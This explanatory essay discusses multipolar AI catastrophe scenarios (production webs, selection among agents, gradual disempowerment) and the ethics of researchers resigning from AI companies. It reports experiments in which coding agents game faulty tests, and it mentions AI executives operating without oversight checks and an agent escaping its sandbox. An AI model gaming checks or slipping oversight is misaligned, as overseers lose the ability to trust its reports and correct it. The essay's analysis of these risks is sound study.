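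### Companies that run without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a story to argue that a catastrophe can happen without anyone choosing it. Competing software firms sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they trade more and more with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

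Because the workers leave with generous pay-offs and goods become very cheap, it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too essential to switch off. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

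In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls such a process robust because it resumes after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one friend to skip dinner.

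In the story, competition favors faster ways of running a company, because companies that use them take business from slower ones. People lose some influence when managers stop making the decisions, and most of the rest when companies no longer need people as workers, suppliers or bankers. Aligning or closing one company changes little, because others take its place.

Three versions of a story can only illustrate robustness, not demonstrate it, because Critch chose each ending. A reader who finds all three plausible probably already believes that competition can overcome whatever boards, courts and voters do about it.

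### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes natural selection as a more general mechanism. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, since companies will customise them differently, build new ones from old ones and copy the most successful. Web browsers have already gone through something similar. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

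Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so would help. It will therefore tend to get better results, and other companies will copy it.

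Less scrupulous agents can become the majority with only a small advantage. If they start as 1 percent of all agents, and in each generation businesses make 10 percent more copies of each of them than of each more scrupulous agent, they will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations and 99 percent after about 96. This can happen without any company changing its mind about lawbreaking.

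But if inspectors caught enough of these agents that businesses made 10 percent fewer copies of them, the agents would disappear by the same arithmetic. The theory of selection shows that whatever gets copied will spread, but it doesn't specify what that will be. Hendrycks takes his evidence that safety loses out from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later switched to systems that learn for themselves, which perform much better but which nobody fully understands.

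This history shows developers trading a safety property for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept deceit or lawbreaking, which bother customers more than obscure inner workings do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived its users, so developers sometimes select against such traits. Hendrycks's point that an agent can also spread by only appearing useful is a partial answer, because buyers and developers can reject only the deception they notice.

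In this scenario, people first lose influence because AI agents work well. Overseers check an agent's work carefully for months and find no mistakes, so the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the agent vaguer goals, a bank account, and the power to hire and fire people. Once AI systems design their own successors, people no longer decide what the next generation will be like.

By that stage, the agents no longer do what their owners want. Hendrycks's argument implies that obedient AI might not last, because some developers will build a less obedient kind that outcompetes it. The argument therefore differs slightly from the claim that disaster could follow even with obedient AI. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that drives this selection.

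### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the version that best fits the claim about obedient AI. It starts from the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that these institutions have always needed human work and thought to function.

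In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages fall, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want to buy.

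Governments similarly need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and avoid antagonising them too much. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would depend on its citizens even less, and soldiers couldn't stop it by refusing to fire on a crowd.

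Culture has had the same kind of safeguard, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it usually died out with them. If AI systems can pass ideas to each other, a harmful idea could survive even after ruining the human communities that held it.

In this account, competition favors any company, ministry or form of entertainment that operates with less human involvement. The pressure comes from business rivals, other states, and consumers who like what AI offers them, including patience and affection. People's influence shrinks without any clear moment of loss. They still vote and shop, but their votes and purchases matter less.

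Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden to the second. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when the state stopped depending on them, and the companies could use their wealth to lobby against the tax. All this could happen even while every AI system carries out the task its operator set. The paper offers ways to measure and slow the process but concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

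The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, even though that dependence helped create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens' wages, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs their work.

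*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies a further gap between handing over decisions and losing control permanently. People who delegate a great deal may still be able to replace the AI systems, overrule them or reform the institutions that use them. Anyone arguing that the loss would be permanent has to show that all realistic ways back disappear. Kulveit and colleagues give strong reasons to expect delegation and weaker ones to expect that nobody could reverse it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A crisis that interrupted this progress might give people a chance to notice what was happening and change course.

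### Would an obedient AI warn its owner?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people want), thought that Critch's story left out the most important step, which is how the companies in the production web come to kill their own shareholders. Christiano agreed that an AI chief executive would compete and invest as hard as its rivals. But if it were working for the shareholders, it would also hand over the proceeds when they asked. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it once did to build factories.

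Such an AI executive would also warn its board about where things were heading. Other companies' shareholders need breathable air too, so their AI executives would have reason to support an agreement. Christiano argued that if nobody gets a warning, the AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the failure is still an alignment failure.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote one of the race models, extended this reply to governments. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. Shulman thought these powers could force companies to slow down and were few enough to strike a deal. They have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than the risk of extinction. But they would need AI advisers that don't lie to them about the danger.

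Critch answered that people might ignore the warnings. At first, the AI executive in his story regularly checks that the board approves of its actions. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Each board wants the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement.

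For Christiano, a central example of misalignment is an AI that keeps its owners happy whenever they look but moves further and further from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks very small shortfalls can add up. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of being one the owner would endorse, the chance that the owner would endorse all of a million independent decisions is practically zero. That is alarming only if the bad decisions are hard to reverse.

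The disagreement is partly about words, since one side calls the same event a failure of alignment and the other a failure to bargain. The rest depends on how much work it takes to keep an AI under control. If a few people can check an AI executive's plans in two days, boards will probably keep checking them, and alignment research can reduce the work further. If checking takes months, a company that insists on it will lose business to one that doesn't. Critch thinks even a modest advantage could accumulate while staying too small at any moment to alarm a regulator.

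Christiano's reply seems right about Critch's original production web story, because Critch doesn't explain there why loyal AI would let its owners suffocate. The reply works less well in two other cases. In the first, owners may get a clear warning and still prefer to race, as they would in a deadlock. Shulman conceded something similar when he said the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks despite honest advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

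The reply also protects mainly those who own AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, most people's problem is that their work is no longer needed. A perfectly loyal AI would warn its shareholders about dangers to them, but it would do nothing for a redundant worker unless the shareholders or a government wanted it to.

The two sides disagree considerably about how likely these outcomes are. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that competing countries or cultures would gradually surrender control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI or group at about 3 percent at most. Shulman expected most of the danger to disappear if AI reliably tried to help its users and didn't lie to them.

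### Which values lose?

All three arguments reflect a suspicion that competition gradually eliminates whatever is good but inefficient. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in a talk, *Can goodness compete?* (2025). The worry is that power wins competitions and isn't the same as goodness, so anyone who gives up some goodness for more power is more likely to win. Carlsmith's examples of what might be lost include leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and consciousness. He compares consciousness to holidays in a very demanding job, where the employer allows only as much time off as keeps the work going, or none.

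Carlsmith warns that "competition" and "winning" are vague in this argument, and that some versions of it are more fundamental than others. The arguments of Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues mix at least two versions with the one he considers hardest:

| What loses | Why it loses | What might save it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | AI works faster and more cheaply | AI that competes on people's behalf |
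| Careful owners | Rivals gain by skipping the checks | Cheaper checks, or an agreement to keep them |
| Good values | They call for spending on things other than growth | Limits on the competition itself |

Carlsmith thinks the hardest problem is that good values may be at an inherent disadvantage. He imagines "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Better alignment can't remove this disadvantage. A perfectly loyal AI working for someone who values leisure and beauty will spend some of that person's resources on them, while agents with locust-like values spend everything on growth.

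In an exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated how large the disadvantage would be. Suppose you save 95 percent of your income and spend the rest on living well, while the average saver puts away 99 percent. Christiano estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is only about 31 percent. Either loss is small for that much growth, so acting on good values would put you at only a slight competitive disadvantage over that period.

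But your share keeps falling. After growth by another factor of 10,000, it would be down by more than half, and it would eventually approach zero. Carlsmith is asking about the very long term, so on this estimate his problem arrives later but isn't solved. The estimate also assumes that the locusts respect property. If they can take what others own, a small lead in military strength matters much more than a slightly higher savings rate.

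Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who care about what is good, and admits that this isn't obvious. Someone worried about the next twenty years can set aside the hardest version of the problem he raises, because badly controlled AI and failed agreements could do far more damage in that time than a difference in savings rates.

### When well-behaved agents work together

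All these arguments assume that a group can behave in ways its members wouldn't alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI agents that write software. Its 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions told it not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most:

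| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The agents had the same training and the same rule against cheating in every row, so a test of single agents would have badly underestimated what a team might do. Agents could also start cheating without an example to copy. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

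Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No work carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. In a separate team experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated despite a warning when the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

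Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Critch calls a process agent-agnostic if it continues regardless of which agents carry it out, but this process depended heavily on the model. This result doesn't establish that Claude is immune, though. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

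The experiments show much less about whole economies. The cheating spread by imitation, since no agent lost business to a rival and no successful agent replaced an unsuccessful one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't fully pass. The habit also didn't last well. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, and a new agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes cheated little more often than usual. For an economy to gradually exclude people, the pressure would have to persist across tasks and generations.

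The agents' cheating shows that a developer can't infer how a thousand copies of a model will behave together from how one copy behaves alone. But the agents were also disobeying their instructions, so the case can't show that obedient AI leads to disaster.

### Somebody always decides

A sceptic can object that if a catastrophe is made up of people's decisions, then people chose it. Someone wrote the sentence that started the cheating in Vaid's teams. In the production web, boards decide to drop the checks on their AI executives, and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, officials decide to automate their ministries.

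People can choose every step that leads to a catastrophe without anyone choosing the catastrophe. Suppose 100 companies each save $50 million a year by ending human review of their AI systems, and each raises the annual chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Together they raise it by 10 percentage points, a risk none of them would have chosen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks as threats that "no single actor intended", which fits this case better than saying that nobody chose anything.

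Critch thinks the production web can be described both as many agents destroying humanity together, each playing a significant part, and as competitive pressure gradually excluding people from control. He compares these descriptions to the chemistry and the biology of one body. The first suggests making every agent care more about human survival, and the second suggests making competition less intense. He thinks both changes are probably necessary. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that it applies where roles in a market explain an outcome better than the particular firms that fill them.

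To defeat the system-level claim, the sceptic has to find someone whose different decision would have changed the outcome. That is hard when thousands of ordinary companies are adopting AI, because a company that refuses mostly just loses customers to its competitors. It is easier in the race to build the most capable model, which is mostly between a handful of companies and two governments. If Shulman is right that a few powers could force a slowdown, and they know it, then they would have chosen to risk any catastrophe they allowed to happen. The idea of a catastrophe that nobody chose therefore fits the slow spread of AI through an economy much better than it fits this race.

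The power to decide differently can also fade. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only talk. The user's freedom to ignore it makes it seem safe in any single exchange, but over a long relationship, both how much advice the user follows and what the user wants can drift, without either change feeling like a loss. A board that has stopped checking its AI executive is in a similar position. It can vote to bring the checks back at any time, but after ten years it may have nobody left who understands the business well enough to carry them out.

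## Does one person's refusal to take part make a difference?

When a researcher leaves a frontier developer, the company usually hires another. Many employees who worry about AI therefore conclude that resigning would achieve nothing. The strength of this argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company did not.

Suppose a researcher adds 0.1 percent to the speed of a company's progress, and a replacement would supply 80 percent of that. Leaving then slows the company by 0.02 percent, or about nine hours over five years. If nobody took over the work, the delay would be nearly two days.

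The 0.02 percent figure covers only one company's speed after it has filled one vacancy. The marginal effect of resigning also depends on where the replacement came from, what the researcher could have changed by staying, what they do after leaving, and how other people react.

### Beyond one vacancy

If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival has a vacancy too. Suppose it hires from a third company of the same size, which then hires someone from outside the industry. If each newcomer supplies 80 percent of what their predecessor did, the three companies slow down by 0.02, 0.016 and 0.013 percent. These slowdowns add up to nearly 0.05 percent, about two and a half times the first company's alone.

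The 80 percent will also vary a lot between jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best researchers as extraordinarily scarce, with pay packages that have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Their replacements may be much worse, or the company may not find any. For a junior job with 500 qualified applicants, the figure could be close to 100 percent.

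AI may make people easier to replace. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day the median researcher there works. For now, losing someone who directs agents well may seriously set a company back. If agents learn to direct themselves, a company could lose most of its researchers without slowing down much, and refusing to work there would achieve less than it does today.

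Someone who leaves an AI company gives up the chance to object from inside. Their replacement may be just as good at the job and more comfortable with the risks, in which case the company's work barely slows.

Refusing can also make a difference through the work a person does instead. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public won't support limits on AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. Chandar and Frazier, who work at universities, worry that society is losing the expertise to govern AI companies as professors and students leave to join those companies. But replaceability reduces these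 benefits too. If METR would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, Benton's move adds only the difference between his work and theirs.

Finally, a resignation can persuade other people that something is wrong. A replacement can take over the researcher's work but can't undo that.

### Private and social stakes

Even a nine-hour delay could matter. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each year of delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point because safety researchers would have longer to work. Nobody knows the real figure. Nine hours is about a thousandth of a year, so it would lower the chance by about 0.001 percentage points. Among 8 billion people, that is about 80,000 fewer expected deaths.

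For the researcher, refusing lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, roughly an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a month. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, avoiding the risk is worth about $130 to the researcher and about $1 trillion to everyone combined. A researcher who cared only about themselves wouldn't give up a good job for $130, but one who gave even a little weight to strangers' lives might give it up.

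The calculation assumes that the researcher's company sets the pace for the industry and that a delay makes the world safer. If a less careful rival would take the lead instead, the researcher's departure could increase the risk.

The same gap between private and social stakes can affect what people believe. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that because one vote almost never decides an election, voters have little reason to find out which policies work and can believe whatever feels best. Similarly, a researcher who wrongly dismisses the danger from AI bears almost none of the harm that mistake causes, while taking the danger seriously might mean giving up a job they love. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he did something like this for years, believing what he needed to believe to continue his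 research.

This theory doesn't fit everything that AI staff report. Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, writes that more senior employees tend to be more worried about extinction, although they presumably have more money at stake. They may have better information. Someone can also admit the danger and still hold a different convenient belief, such as the belief, described in Zarkesh's letter, that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead.

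### Can an act be wrong if it makes no difference?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

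To show what is wrong with the claim that a contribution too small to notice does no harm, Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the next, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answered that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of each of 100 lunches, which adds up to one lunch.

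This doesn't answer the weapons scientist, because if a 101st bandit were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, dropping out would save no beans. Glover looked instead at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. He also discussed a view he drew from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway.

Derek Parfit developed the problem further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in "moral mathematics". One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you count your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you will stay. But the miners will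 be saved whether or not you stay, so ten more people will live if you leave.

Parfit thought that replaceability matters, and his example applies to safety work as much as to dangerous work. A safety researcher at Anthropic can't count a share of everything the team achieves as a reason to stay, because the team might have achieved most of it with someone else in the job.

In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. For AI, this means asking what would happen if a whole group of researchers refused. A company that can replace any one of its 200 best researchers may be unable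 to replace all 200. Taking part could therefore be wrong even for someone whose own departure would still change nothing.

Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. An engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component fails and causes a catastrophe. But with enough components in enough reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

### Small chances of a large effect

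Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, answer the argument that one person's choice makes no difference by pointing to the small chance that it has a large effect. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect, but every 25th triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know whether theirs is the 25th has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken.

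A similar argument could apply to resignations. Suppose a company postpones its next model by 50 days for every 50 researchers who resign. Most resignations would have no effect on the date, but a researcher who doesn't know how many others have left has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a 50-day delay by resigning, so the expected delay is one day.

Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that the expected effect of one act can be far from the average. In one of his examples, a man prints many more T-shirts each month than he ever sells. Buying one more has almost no chance of changing how many he prints, even though his customers together are the reason he prints any. Supply chains and AI companies often have this kind of slack. If a training run can't start until new chips arrive in March, finishing the code in January instead of February won't make it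 start sooner. A researcher who knows this can't assume a 1 in 50 chance of causing the delay. However, a researcher who is the only person able to fix the training code could cause a much longer delay than average.

Julia Nefsky raises a different objection in a 2011 reply to Kagan, doubting that there always has to be a threshold. If a harm grows so gradually that no single act makes anyone noticeably worse off, there may be no decisive act, and therefore no small chance of being decisive to multiply by the size of the harm. This is less of a problem when the harm is extinction, because a species either survives or doesn't, than when it is the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where nobody can point to the day people stopped being in charge.

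In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests that an act can help to bring about a result that doesn't depend on it, as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act. On this view, a researcher can help to bring about a slowdown by resigning if the slowdown might still fail because too few people refuse to take part. But the same reasoning applies to a colleague who stays to do safety research, since that research could fail because too few people do it. Nefsky's proposal explains why neither of them is wasting their time, but it doesn't show which is doing more good.

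### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his posts. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

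He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He didn't argue that his own absence would slow Anthropic down. He hoped that developers could agree to slow down together, and thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had made this more achievable.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners". So his resignation is good evidence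 that he was sincere, but it does little to show that Anthropic had already done anything wrong.

After four months, Coxon probably had less influence inside Anthropic to lose than a senior colleague would have. His work also contributed directly to making models more capable. Both facts make the case for leaving stronger for him than for a long-serving safety researcher.

### Bengio's letter

A month later, Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at a frontier developer, since employees have access to far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. He asks those who stay to think honestly about whether they are willing to contribute to work that could end in catastrophe, but he doesn't condemn them.

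He mainly argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each American company must get there before the others. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

That doesn't fully answer the no-difference argument, because even if every company is unprepared, one of them might still build the system whether or not a particular employee resigns. Bengio quotes Coxon describing fatalism among colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part as safe as possible. This fatalism can be self-fulfilling if thousands of people share it, because each of them is then available to replace the others, but a single employee who gives it up doesn't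 change what the rest will do.

Bengio's stronger point is about the work people could do elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that it lacks time and "people like you". The letter is therefore partly a recruitment notice, so he has an interest in its conclusion, but he also gives readers a specific alternative to compare with their current job.

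The appeal could backfire, because it will persuade the people who care most about safety. If a company loses 50 safety researchers and none of the researchers who make models more capable, it might move just as fast with fewer precautions. Whether that is worse depends on how much the 50 were achieving, and Bengio thinks it wasn't enough.

### Why others stayed

Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In his reply, which *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* quotes in full, he also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence but was "trying its best". Marks said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible competitors would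 otherwise build the technology. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

Joe Carlsmith had already given a much fuller defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which explains his decision to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

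Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It contributes to the AI race, but a frontier developer can also set an example in testing for dangers, share evidence of them and support regulation. His decision to work there doesn't depend on this belief, because he thinks he could work at a company that did more harm than good overall if his own work there did good.

This is the same reasoning as in Parfit's rescue, where the question is what changes if one person acts differently. It works best for jobs like Carlsmith's. A replacement would do the job less well if he is unusually well suited to writing rules for an AI's behaviour, and the work probably does little to speed up the company. The argument doesn't apply to a pretraining researcher, because that job mainly produces a more capable model.

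Carlsmith also lists what staying might cost:

- Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which leaves the field exposed to one company's mistakes.
- Working there could limit what he says in public. He agreed to get approval for writing about his work at the company, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself.
- His colleagues, salary and shares might change his views. He plans to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave.
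- Outsiders might take his presence as an endorsement of the company.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. This is the no-difference argument applied to companies instead of employees. If three companies all rely on it, each is the "someone else" that justifies the other two. His own solution is enforceable restraint that binds everyone, and he says Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race by itself. He believes that in the meantime someone has to work out how to make these systems safe, since a pause would only provide time for that work.

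There is some evidence that employees can change a company's decisions. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. However, a spokesperson said that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drives the company's policies, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political opposition and safety incidents. With several possible causes at once, it is hard to tell how much the employees contributed, and Coxon's admirers face the same difficulty.

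### What followed, and what the resignation caused

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people within days. The resignation clearly caused some of the many developments in the weeks afterwards, but not all of them.

| What followed | Date in 2026 | Evidence of a link | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger and Marks agreed in public | By 9 September | Both were replying to Coxon | None needed for the timing, though they already held these views |
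| Benton explained his departure | 11 September | He wrote that the resignation made him want to say more now | He had left two weeks earlier and planned to write about it |
| American and British politicians called for action | Within about 48 hours | Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon | Sanders already wanted AI regulation |
| OpenAI paused frontier training | 20 September | None | An AI agent had escaped its sandbox |
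| Bengio urged staff to leave | 8 October | He quoted Coxon | Other recent incidents, and his own long-standing fears |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | 30 November | None in public | Protests, criticism from researchers, and Amodei's stated wish for a higher standard |

Some of the relevant events also came before the resignation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees asked for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training, but OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The companies' record was therefore mixed before Coxon wrote anything, and anyone who claims he changed their course has to show a change from that starting point.

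Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 carried a very similar message and drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so seniority can't explain the difference.

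Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive. Opposition to data centres had drawn little attention when Leike left, but by September 2026, 64 percent of Americans in one survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Another possibility is an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can start almost by chance. Colleagues still working at Anthropic also publicly supported Coxon, which may have made the story more convincing.

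If these explanations are right, much of the effect of Coxon's decision came from circumstances he didn't control. The same resignation two years earlier might have reached only a small fraction of the audience. This makes it hard for the next person to predict what leaving will achieve, since the public may by then be even more receptive, or tired of such warnings.

Reaching people also doesn't necessarily change what companies do. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Sanders promised on 9 September to introduce a bill soon to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Lichtenberg describes him as already working on such legislation, so the resignation may have brought him attention rather than given him the idea. Two months later, Coxon told a Stanford audience that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind", as Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic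 researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

### When leaving does more than staying

On the invented figures used earlier, the delay from one resignation lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. An employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the company to adopt a precaution that lowers the risk by two percentage points would reduce the expected risk twice as much by staying. If the resignation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about a law that lowered the risk by five percentage points, leaving would reduce it more than staying. Nobody can estimate such chances well, but even very small ones can outweigh the effect of the lost labour, so who fills the vacancy may matter less than the no-difference argument assumes.

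| Leaving probably has more effect if | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| The job makes models more capable and few people can do it | Vacancies last for months, and projects that lose people slip further than similar projects that don't |
| The company rarely listens to worried staff | Internal records of objections that hardly ever changed a launch or a safety rule |
| The person has better work to go to | The new employer had no comparable candidate |
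| Other people will respond | Applicants, colleagues or legislators change plans that they had already made, and give the resignation as the reason |

Very little of this evidence is public. Companies know how long their vacancies last and how often objections succeed, but they have little reason to publish either. Employees who have stayed know the most about whether staying works, but they have an interest in believing that it does, and former employees have an interest in believing that it doesn't.

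An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Coxon says, more cynically, that the companies talk about slowing down only to avoid a mass exodus. In both accounts, the influence of employees who stay depends on the company believing they might leave. Employees have less of this influence if the company expects them to stay whatever it does, and they use it up by resigning.

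## Do incentives excuse the people who follow them?

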